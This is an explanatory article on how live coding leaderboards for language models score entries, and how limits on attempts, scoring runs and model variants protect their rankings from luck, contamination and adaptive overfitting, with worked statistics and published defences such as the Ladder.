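# Live coding leaderboards with single-attempt submissions: how submission limits protect rankings from overfitting and gaming

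## What live coding leaderboards score and what counts as an attempt

A live coding leaderboard is a public ranking of language models by how many recent programming problems they can solve. Some boards rank the models alone, while others rank coding agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a terminal and a file editor. "Live" means that organisers keep adding new problems, because old ones spread across the internet with their solutions and end up in the training data of later models. Researchers call this contamination, and it has damaged some well-known fixed benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason for abandoning a test set that the company had published in August 2024 and whose scores had become standard in model releases.

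Even with new problems, entrants (the companies, groups and individuals that submit something for ranking) can rise without a better model by trying more often than their rivals. They can send the judge several solutions to the same problem, repeat the whole test until they get a lucky score, or enter a dozen slightly different versions of one model. Leaderboards restrict this with rules usually called "single attempt" or "one submission", but the same name covers quite different restrictions. Following a problem from its publication to the final ranking helps to tell them apart.

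### From a new problem to a rank

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic scrapers to collect problems from contest sites such as LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. For each problem, it stores the statement, a set of tests, the contest date and, where available, a correct solution. It discards problems that accept more than one output, because its checker only compares a program's output with the expected one. It uses the site's own tests where they are released, and otherwise has a language model write small programs that generate test inputs. The model being tested receives the statement and a few worked examples, then writes a program. The problem counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test, meaning the test cases that the model does not see.

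Problems from real software projects take more steps to prepare. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard run by the cloud company Nebius, draws on GitHub, where users report bugs or request features in "issues" and developers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. They kept those that developers had merged, that resolved a single issue, and that added or changed tests as well as other code, which left about 153,400. They then separated each human fix into the repair and its tests, and ran the tests in a fresh installation of the project. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed before the repair, every such test passed after it, and no previously passing test failed. This left 21,336 tasks, from which they chose 294 for their first benchmark.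 The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix, edits the files, and submits its changes. The developers' tests determine whether those changes solve the task.

Whatever the source, the verdict is binary, and the score is the share of problems solved. Sorting entrants by that share gives the ranking.

An attempt here is one solution sent to the judge for a verdict, and a lot of trial and error can come before it. SWE-rebench instructs its models to reproduce the bug, run the project's existing tests and revise until satisfied, then use a special command that submits the work and ends the session. In early 2026 one model on the board, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averaged roughly 154 turns per problem. Those turns count as one attempt because only the final version is run against the hidden tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026)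 points out that the models get one chance to submit, while developers mostly revise in response to feedback.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Each output is a sample, and p is the chance that one sample solves a given problem. Pass@1 is the average of p over all the problems. Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k independent samples solves a problem, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for each problem. If p is 0.3 for every problem, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83.

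Organisers have to estimate p. LiveCodeBench draws ten samples per problem and takes the fraction that are correct. Hugging Face's *Introducing the LiveCodeBench Leaderboard* (2024) gives the same rule as a formula, total correct answers divided by total attempts. For pass@k, the usual estimate from n samples, of which c are correct, is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The subtracted term is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one.

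A pass@1 score can be based on many attempts. The average of ten attempts estimates how a single attempt would perform, and is more precise than the result of one attempt. Counting only the best of the ten gives pass@10, which measures whether at least one succeeds. How a leaderboard combines attempts therefore matters more than how many it makes. Readers also need to know what each attempt included. In LiveCodeBench's separate "self-repair" track, a model that fails receives the error message or a failing test and writes a second program, and the result is also called pass@1.

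The two measures can differ widely. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini at medium effort on contest problems and converted its results to the rating scale used for human contestants. The model's rating was 1793 at pass@1 and 2334 at pass@10. The order of models can also change. On the 57 problems from February 2026, SWE-rebench (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first, with an average of 65.3% solved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview seventh, with 62.3%. At pass@5, Gemini ranks first with 75.4%, against 70.2% for Opus. That gap is only three problems (43 against 40), so this particular reversal deserves little weight.

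A third measure, pass^3, is the share of tasks that a model solves in all three trials. Snorkel AI (2026) reports it on its Senior SWE-Bench board. In a talk about SWE-rebench, Badertdinov (2026) treats pass@5 as a sign of a model's potential and success in all five runs as a sign of its reliability. Results from February show why one might want both. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 problems at least once and Opus solved 40, but Opus solved 34 every time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 24.

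### What a date protects against

LiveCodeBench uses contest dates to guard against contamination. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing new enters its training data. If the cutoff is the end of November 2023, the board can score the model only on problems from December 2023 onward. If a model's developer does not publish a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. Visitors to the board can adjust the date range and see how the scores change.

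The method also detects contamination. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, released in September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August of that year. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems published after November 2023, its official cutoff. Each two-month window held only about 40 LeetCode problems, so the score for any one window is noisy. Contamination is still the natural explanation, because harder contests would have lowered every model's scores in the same months, and these models' scores fell at different times, each close to the model's own release or cutoff date.

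SWE-rebench compares the date of each issue with the model's release date and marks a score in red if any of the problems are older than the model. This happens quite often. For example, GPT-5.4's version is dated March 5, 2026, later than every problem in the February set, so its fifth place there is potentially contaminated under this rule.

It is harder to say how much contamination inflates scores on older benchmarks. Badertdinov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% of SWE-rebench's fresh problems from March and April 2025. Some of that gap must come from differences between the problems, since human reviewers had removed unsolvable issues from SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench relied on automatic filters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score fell only two points, from 11.3% to 9.3%.

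Date checks do not limit repeated attempts. They establish that a problem was absent from the training data, but not how many times an entrant has since run it or how many versions of a model the entrant compared before choosing one. A provider with twenty candidate versions, all trained before June and so all able to pass the date check, could score every one on July's problems and submit the best.

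Once the problems are published, anyone can attempt them repeatedly in private. The SWE-rebench set, which had grown to 860 Python tasks by June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026), can be run by anyone, and Inspect Evals' *LiveCodeBench-Pro* provides software for running and judging that benchmark locally. Publishing the problems lets outsiders check the results, but an organiser who wants to limit attempts has to score entries before entrants know the problems.

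### Three limits under one name

A "single-attempt" rule can limit how many times an entrant attempts each problem, how many scoring runs an entrant gets, or how many variants a provider enters. A scoring run is one pass over the whole problem set that yields a score, and variants are different versions of a model, a prompt or an agent. An invented example with 100 problems and three entrants shows how each of these can change the ranking.

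Alder's model solves the same 50 problems every time and never solves the others. Birch's model always solves 44 problems and has a 50% chance on each of another 8, for an average of 48. Cedar's model always solves 30 and has a 40% chance on each of another 40, for an average of 46. With one attempt per problem, one scoring run and one variant each, the expected order is Alder, Birch, Cedar.

Suppose everyone now gets three attempts per problem, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Alder stays at 50 because its model's answers never vary. Birch rises to 51. Cedar has a 1 − 0.6^3, or 78%, chance of solving each of its 40 uncertain problems, so its expected score rises to about 61. The order has reversed, although the same rule applies to all three. This ranking is defensible because Cedar's model is the best of the three for a user who can make three attempts and reliably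 recognise the right answer. It becomes misleading only when someone presents it as a pass@1 ranking, or when Cedar alone gets the extra attempts.

A leaderboard could also allow one attempt per problem but let entrants repeat the whole run and keep their best score. Cedar has about a 7% chance of beating Alder's 50 in any single run. Over ten runs, it has about a 54% chance of doing so at least once, and its best run will typically score 51. This time the higher score isn't accurate for any user, because it comes from picking the luckiest of ten runs and Cedar's model will still solve an average of 46 problems in 100.

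Finally, a leaderboard might limit everyone to one attempt and one run but not limit variants. Birch enters five versions of its model that differ only in the wording of the prompt, and they score 45, 47, 48, 49 and 52. Birch announces the last one and takes first place. That prompt may be slightly better, or it may have happened to suit these 100 problems, and it is impossible to tell which from the five scores alone.

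| What the rules allow | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, one scoring run, one variant | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| Three attempts per problem for everyone | 50 | 51 | 61 |
| Best of ten scoring runs, used by Cedar | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| Best of five variants, used by Birch | 50 | 52 | 46 |

Limiting one of these kinds of attempt but not another may achieve little, because entrants can often substitute one for the other. Suppose the board allows one attempt per problem in each run, permits three runs, and reports which problems passed. If entrants submit finished programs, Cedar can use the third run to resubmit the programs that passed in the first two, along with new attempts at the remaining problems, and reach the 61 that the limit on attempts was supposed to prevent. Entrants can evade a limit on scoring runs in a similar way if variants are unlimited, since Cedar can enter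 the same model ten times under ten names.

### The rules in force

The boards in the table below differ in who runs the model. On LiveCodeBench, the launch instructions from Hugging Face have entrants run the published software on their own machines and send in their results by form. The instructions state no limit on runs, and one would be nearly impossible to enforce under that arrangement. The teams behind the other boards run the models themselves. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bot to submit each program to Codeforces, where the contest site's own judge checks it. It allows eight attempts per problem, with penalty points for failures before a success. The K Prize, a contest for open models that the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski announced in *Konwinski Prize* (2024), fixes entries before its problems exist.

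| Board | Source of problems | Who runs the model | Attempts per problem | Scoring runs per entrant | When the entry is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests | The entrant, with the board's software | Ten, averaged into pass@1 | No stated limit | No freeze; problems must postdate the training cutoff |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Codeforces, ICPC, IOI and similar contests | The organisers | One for the ranking; up to ten in a side experiment | No stated limit | No freeze; organisers check cutoff or release dates |
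| CodeElo | Codeforces contests (May to November 2024 in the published ranking) | The organisers, with Codeforces as judge | Up to eight, with penalties | No stated limit | No freeze; organisers use recent contests |
| SWE-rebench | GitHub issues with merged pull requests | The organisers, in one common harness | Five, averaged; pass@5 shown beside the average | Five, all counted; some re-runs | No freeze; scores on problems older than the model carry a mark |
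| K Prize (first round) | GitHub issues gathered after the deadline | The organisers, on the contest platform Kaggle | Not stated in the announcements | Not stated in the announcements | At the submission deadline |

As of late 2026, none of these five leaderboards enforces a strict single attempt, if that means one attempt per problem, one scoring run and one variant. LiveCodeBench Pro ranks by one attempt per problem but publishes no limit on scoring runs or variants. The K Prize has the firmest timing rule but may no longer be active. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, reported 616 teams in the first round and promised a next phase, but no later round seems to have taken place. The first-round winner solved 7.5% of the problems, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*.

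SWE-rebench deliberately departs from the single attempt. Its team runs every model five times in the same harness, the software that gives a model its problem and tools and collects the answer. It reports the average with a standard error, which limits how much a model gains from one lucky run, and warns that showing only the best run would overstate a model's ability. The team also repeats some runs for technical reasons, which affects one or two models a month by Badertdinov's account, and he notes that careless re-running of failures can quietly change what a score measures. SWE-rebench doesn't limit the number of variants either. The February table has six rows for OpenAI models, two of them GPT-5.3-Codex at different reasoning settings, though readers can at least see from those rows how many chances the company had. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports a move from monthly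 sets to larger batches, beginning with 110 tasks from March to May. This should steady the scores, but the earliest problems in each batch will be older by the time the team uses them.

The *SWE MERA Challenge* (2026), a contest outside the table that ended in November, came closest to a strict single-attempt rule in late 2026. It told its 156 participants to give each task exactly one attempt and computed pass@1 as the share of tasks solved. In the first stage, participants ran the public tasks themselves and could see their provisional score before uploading it, so the rule depended on their honesty and on the logs they had to keep for inspection. From the second stage on, the organisers ran the entries on hidden tasks but allowed three scoring runs a day over 29 days, so a team could collect up to 87 scores. For the last three days, they switched to 60 new private tasks and allowed only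 one run a day.

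## Estimating how much choosing the best of several entries inflates a score

A team that collects 87 scores, as the SWE MERA Challenge allowed, can expect its best score to overstate its ability, even if it changes nothing between runs. The highest of several scores is usually the highest partly because of luck, a selection effect that statisticians also call the winner's curse. A team that adjusts later variants based on earlier scores can gain more, but the estimates below exclude that extra gain.

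### The formula

Suppose a provider has k variants that are all equally good. Each would solve 60% of problems in the long run, and the leaderboard scores them all on the same 200 problems. The standard error of each score, meaning the typical distance between the score and the long-run rate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A provider that enters one variant is about as likely to score too low as too high. If it enters k variants and shows only the best, the expected inflation is:

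standard error × m(k) × √(1 − ρ)

Here m(k) is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an exact integral for such values. For the largest of k draws, it is m(k) = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The factor k appears because any of the draws could be the largest, and Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 all fall below it. A table from the University of Washington lists m(2) as 0.56 and m(10) as 1.54. The value then grows slowly, to about 2.00 for 27 draws and 2.25 for 50.

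The factor √(1 − ρ) adjusts for the luck that variants share. If the 200 problems happen to suit a model family, all of its variants score higher, so this shared luck doesn't add to the gain from choosing the best one. That gain comes only from the luck that differs between variants. This luck accounts for a share 1 − ρ of the variance, so its standard deviation is the standard error times √(1 − ρ).

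| Expected inflation in points (200 problems, 60% pass rate) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 variants | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Best of 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Best of 10 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Best of 27 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

The formula also applies to repeated runs of a single model, such as Cedar's ten. Cedar's average of 46 problems in 100 has a standard error of about 5 points, and its runs' scores correlate at about 0.61 because every run faces the same problems. The best of the ten runs should therefore score about 4.8 points above the average (5 × 1.54 × √0.39), which is consistent with the best score of 51 in the earlier example.

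Adding problems reduces the inflation only slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so halving the inflation takes four times as many. On a board with 800 problems, choosing the best of 27 variants that correlate at 0.5 would still inflate the score by about 2.4 points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

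The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to count the anonymous models that providers were testing before release.

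They attributed 27 of these private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Adding the Arena's separate board for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified each model's maker by asking the model. Providers could see their private variants' scores and publish only the one they preferred. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing Cohere's model to users less often than rivals' models.

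Singh and colleagues simulated the consequences with two families of models, A and B. Family A is weaker on average, but it ends up ranked higher because its provider privately tests several variants and publishes the best, while B's provider enters just one. The same can happen on a coding leaderboard. On the 200-problem board, a provider with a true pass rate of 60% that publishes the best of ten variants (with ρ = 0.5) can expect a score of about 63.8%, which would put it ahead of a single entry with a true rate of 63%.

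The size of the effect on the Arena itself is harder to estimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 rating points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. In a small experiment on the Arena, the researchers also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

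The gap between the identical copies is no larger than chance would ordinarily produce. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error was about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. A provider that publishes the better of two such scores exploits this noise and gains about 6 points on average.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Using a simulation, LMArena estimated the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

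Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, raises two objections to the simulated gains. The size of the gains depends entirely on how widely the simulation spreads the variants' scores, which was an arbitrary choice. The gains also combine luck with real differences in quality, although finding the best model is, in the note's words, "part of a benchmark's job".

Both objections are fair, and the second applies to the formula above, which assumes equally good variants. Suppose instead that the true pass rates of the 27 variants on the 200-problem board have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the same as the individual part of the noise when ρ = 0.5. The best score will be about 6.9 points above the family's average. Half of that gap will be real, because the variant that scores highest is also likely to be better, and the other half will be luck. Users benefit from the real half if the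 provider releases that variant, but a rival with one entry could not search for its own best version.

The operators' 11 points are also compatible with the Cohere experiment. On the Arena, each variant meets different users and prompts, so ρ should be close to zero. The formula then gives 11 points for 50 variants with a standard error of about 5, and about 24 points with the standard error of the two Cohere copies. The inflation therefore depends heavily on how many votes a provider collects before choosing.

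The inflation also fades after release, as the operators point out, because votes keep arriving. If 3,000 early votes overstate a rating by 11 points, adding 3,000 new votes reduces the error to about 5.5 points, and adding 27,000 reduces it to about 1. But on a coding leaderboard, a score on one batch of problems stays inflated until the organisers run the same entry on new problems.

LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule has since become broader and vaguer. Arena, as LMArena is now called, treats the score of any model that it tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in after release, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Providers may still test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", with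 no numerical cap. Both rules were already in the April 30 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Arena sends the results of anonymous tests privately to the provider and then removes the model, so leaderboard readers cannot tell how many variants a provider tried. Arena may also have a commercial reason to avoid a strict cap on variants. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

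### Caps on variants

Singh and colleagues proposed a strict, public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. The limit would apply to each provider as a whole rather than to each type or size of model, because outsiders cannot check which model is running behind a company's interface. They also wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of variants the provider would rather withdraw.

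A cap has to be low to reduce inflation much. With ρ = 0.5 on the 200-problem board, limiting a provider to three variants instead of 27 reduces the expected inflation from 4.9 points to 2.1, but a limit of ten reduces it only to 3.8. The period the cap covers also matters, because a provider limited to three variants at a time can still test 27 in nine rounds. Singh and colleagues elsewhere describe the cap as covering a whole model launch, which prevents this. On a coding leaderboard, the natural period is one batch of problems.

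Providers under the same cap can still gain different advantages. Three near-copies that correlate at 0.9 add about 0.9 points to the best score, while three very different variants could add up to 2.9. Providers would therefore have a reason to make their variants different just to raise their best score. Publishing every variant's score lets readers see how many chances the provider had, though it doesn't lower the best score.

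A cap of one entry removes the inflation completely, as long as the provider chose its entry without seeing scores on these problems. The provider can still compare any number of variants on its own tests, but it may choose the wrong one. Singh and colleagues note that developers typically finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and a single-entry rule will sometimes leave the best of them off the leaderboard. That is a real loss if the leaderboard is meant to measure the best each provider can offer, though a smaller one than publishing scores that the entrants cannot reproduce.

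### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know k or ρ. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants a provider could have tried before its published lead over a particular rival stopped being convincing.

They start from the assumption least favourable to the provider's claim, that all k variants are exactly as good as the rival. They then calculate the chance that the best variant would lead by at least the published margin. If that chance is 5% or less, k passes. The largest k that passes is the answer for one assumed correlation, and repeating the calculation for other correlations produces a curve.

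The chance that at least one of k variants leads the rival by m or more, with m measured in standard errors of a single score, is the average of 1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k over the possible values of G. G is the luck that affects all k leads together, including the rival's own luck. For any given G, the remaining luck is independent from variant to variant, so the kth power is the chance that every lead stays below m.

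A value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56, for instance, would mean that the lead holds up even if the provider chose from as many as 17 variants, provided every pair correlates at 0.56 or more. The lowest correlation between any two variants matters, rather than the average, because a single unusual variant among many near-copies gives the provider another good chance of a lucky score. Passing the test shows only that at least one of the provider's variants beats the rival, not necessarily the one on the leaderboard.

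On the 200-problem board, suppose that models from different providers correlate at 0.5, about what Yang and Chen measured. A lead over a rival then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a provider that tried only one variant needs a lead of 5.7 points to pass a one-sided 5% test. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of variants and assumes nothing about their correlation, raises this to about 10 points for 27 variants. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones in the scenarios they consider, which would put the required lead between 8 and 9.6 points.

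### Which correlation to use

The correlation in these calculations must be calculated from the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen tested five fine-tuned versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Pooling all the questions gives a correlation of 0.90 between versions. But the leaderboard they were studying ranks models by an average that weights each test equally, and on that average the correlation is only 0.46.

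The difference comes from GSM8K, the smaller test. A score based on fewer questions is noisier, so GSM8K contributes 91% of the variance in the equal-weight average even though it supplies under 9% of the questions. The five versions correlate at 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these correlations by each test's share of the variance gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94, or about 0.45. For 27 variants on the 200-problem board, the estimated inflation would be 2.2 points with a correlation of 0.90 and 5.1 points with 0.46.

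A coding leaderboard that ranks by the share of problems solved avoids this trap because every problem has the same weight. If it instead averages separate scores for, say, contest problems and GitHub issues, the category with fewer problems will probably contribute most of the noise.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a new draw of problems. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as blocks, rather than treating questions as independent, the correlation on the ranked score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. GitHub issues from the same project might also need to be grouped. Grouping doesn't necessarily reduce the inflation, because it can raise the standard error as well as the correlation, so both values in the formula must come from the same assumption.

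Measurements of other model families, on tests other than coding, don't settle what ρ is for a private family. Yang and Chen found average correlations from 0.66 to 0.86 in 12 public families, while most of the families they trained themselves had medians between 0.42 and 0.58. One family they trained by preference optimisation, which changed the model very little, reached 0.81. With 0.42 and 0.86 as rough limits for ρ, choosing the best of 27 variants would inflate the score on the 200-problem board by between 2.6 and 5.3 points.

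### An audit of published leads

Yang and Chen applied their method to 394 pairs of neighbouring entries from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of open models. In 391 of these pairs, the higher-ranked entry was not demonstrably better, even before they allowed for any hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, far below the 1.64 needed to pass the test.

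The result is less damaging to the leaderboard than it sounds, because neighbours in a list of nearly 400 models are bound to be close. A lead too small to establish doesn't show that two models are equal, and a model might still be clearly better than the one twenty places below it. But the audit does show that ordinary noise is the first reason to doubt a one-place difference, and that hidden variants matter mainly for the few leads large enough to pass an ordinary statistical test.

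One of those belonged to the top-ranked model, which led by 2.61 standard errors. A lead that large would occur by chance about 0.45% of the time, so it remains significant under a Bonferroni correction for up to 11 variants. For it to remain significant with 27, the variants would have to correlate at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more once Yang and Chen allow for the uncertainty in their own estimates. In the most similar of the 12 public families, the least correlated pair had a correlation of 0.79, which is between those two thresholds, so the claim remains undecided. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every version of the test at the assumed correlation of 0.56.

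The figure of 27 comes from the Arena, and nobody has shown that providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested that many variants. Yang and Chen suggest that organisers ask entrants how many candidates they had and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores, though they add that a declared number alone proves little.

### Corrections for the winner's curse

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for correcting the winning score itself when a developer has searched through many prompts or programs built around one model. The developer first freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside problems not used in the search. SIREN repeatedly splits those problems into two halves, uses one half to give better-scoring candidates more weight, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half. The estimate is the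 average score over ten splits.

In tests on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models, the best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. However, much of that gap exists because the two methods measure different things. At the setting used, SIREN weights candidates almost equally, giving one that scores five percentage points more than another only about 5% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average performance, and a good candidate should beat it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. The experiments support separating selection from scoring, but they are weak evidence that the best scores were badly inflated.

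SIREN needs the complete frozen shortlist, every candidate's result on every problem, and a separate pool of problems. A developer has all three, and an organiser who runs every variant could too, but an outsider who sees one published score has none of them. SIREN's guarantees also don't cover searches that keep using the results to generate new candidates.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a correction that outsiders can use if a leaderboard releases every displayed entry's result on every task. The method, RULER, draws thousands of random samples of the tasks, each smaller than the full set, and ranks the entries again on each sample. It then measures how far the top entry's score in each sample exceeds its score on the full set. The average excess, scaled down to allow for the smaller samples, is the estimated inflation of the first-place score.

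On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries in the data, this reduced the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the formula would have given an inflation of nearly 5 points. The estimate is much lower because most entries scored too low to compete for first place and the leaders tend to solve the same tasks. Still, 0.9 points is large for that leaderboard, whose top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven of those times by less than the estimated inflation. RULER placed 13 entries in the leading group, without enough evidence to separate them.

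Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than a full benchmark would produce, because each ranking used only half the tasks. On all 128 coding tasks in LiveBench, another benchmark, the correction was 1.1 points.

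RULER treats each entry's answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for the randomness in generating them. It also corrects only for selection among the entries in the table. If a provider tried 27 variants and published one, the other 26 aren't in the table, so resampling it cannot show how much choosing among all 27 raised the published score.

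## Limiting what repeated scores reveal about hidden problems

Repeated scoring lets an entrant choose the best of several finished variants, and it also reveals information about the hidden problems. An entrant who changes their entry after each score and resubmits it on the same problems learns a little from each result, and can eventually fit the entry to problems they have never read. Researchers call this adaptive reuse. It requires no leak or bad intent, and the clearest demonstration comes from contests in which every answer is yes or no.

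### A majority vote of random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant can climb such a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose each submission answers 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are hidden, and the leaderboard returns the share it got right. The entrant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of 0.8 points, so about half of the lists score above 50%, averaging 50.6%. The entrant keeps only those lists and combines them into a final one, using the most common answer among them for each question.

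A surviving list is right on any one question only slightly more often than a coin flip. But these small advantages add up across 500 lists while the errors mostly cancel, so the final list scores about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best of the 1,000 random lists. The final list would score 50% on new questions.

The chance that the vote gets a question right is roughly Φ(0.8 × √(m/n)), where m is the number of lists in the vote, n is the number of hidden labels, and Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. The gain from voting at first grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the gain from picking the luckiest list hardly grows after the first few dozen. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, made the attack more efficient by reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that every list could be used in the vote.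 On 1,000 labels, the score reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% the formula predicts.

Blum and Hardt also tried the attack under settings like those of the contest platform Kaggle, with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the live score. The final list scored well above chance on those 4,000 and stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. The entrant did not need to know which labels counted. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, which works even if each score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels that count. This is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels and 7 for 200.

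### What an entrant can tune when the answers are programs

Programs are much harder to attack this way. A coin flip gets a yes/no question right half the time, but a random string of characters practically never passes a hidden test, so random submissions would all score zero, leaving no lucky ones to keep. A program assembled by line-by-line vote from several others would also be unlikely to run. On boards where the organisers run the model, entrants submit the model or agent itself instead of answers.

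Entrants can still tune every choice that applies to the whole entry. These choices include the prompt wording, the sampling settings that control how random the output is, the tools, the number of turns and, if an entry may use several models, which model handles which problem. An entrant who makes these choices by looking at the score will end up with some that suit only these problems.

Letting an entrant choose between models for each problem makes the majority-vote attack fully possible again. Suppose an entrant has two models that each solve 120 of a board's 200 hidden problems. Both models solve 90 of the problems, neither solves another 50, and each solves 30 that the other fails. The entrant writes a router, a small program that reads each problem and decides which model gets it. If the router chooses by something irrelevant, such as a checksum of the problem's text, it will solve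 about 120 problems, like either model alone. Its choices affect the score only on the 60 problems that exactly one model solves, and for each of those the choice of model works like a yes/no label.

The entrant can therefore submit many random routers, reverse the ones that score below 60%, and combine them by majority vote. The SWE MERA Challenge allowed 87 scores, enough for 86 random routers and a final one. By the formula, the final router would send about 50 of the 60 disputed problems to the right model and score 70%. On new problems it would score only 60%.

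This calculation assumes that each model gives the same result every time. Real models vary from run to run, which makes each score less informative and slows the attack. The attack also requires a board that accepts the entrant's own routing code. SWE-rebench uses a common harness, so an entrant cannot tune the prompt or the routing against the score and can only submit a different model.

### The Ladder

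Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the scores. The organiser chooses a step size and displays only the entrant's best score so far. The organiser scores each new submission privately and compares the result with the displayed score. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the organiser displays it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the old score stays, and the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

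Here is a short run on 200 problems with a step of two points:

| Submission | Actual score | Score needed for an update | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | Any | 60% |
| 2 | 61.5% | Above 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 59.0% | Above 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 62.5% | Above 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 63.5% | Above 64% | 62% |
| 6 | 64.5% | Above 64% | 64% |

The entrant cannot tell that the second submission did better than the third, and the majority vote relies on small differences like this. Zheng shows that the explicit margin is nearly redundant, because an organiser can get almost the same effect by displaying the best score so far, rounded to the step.

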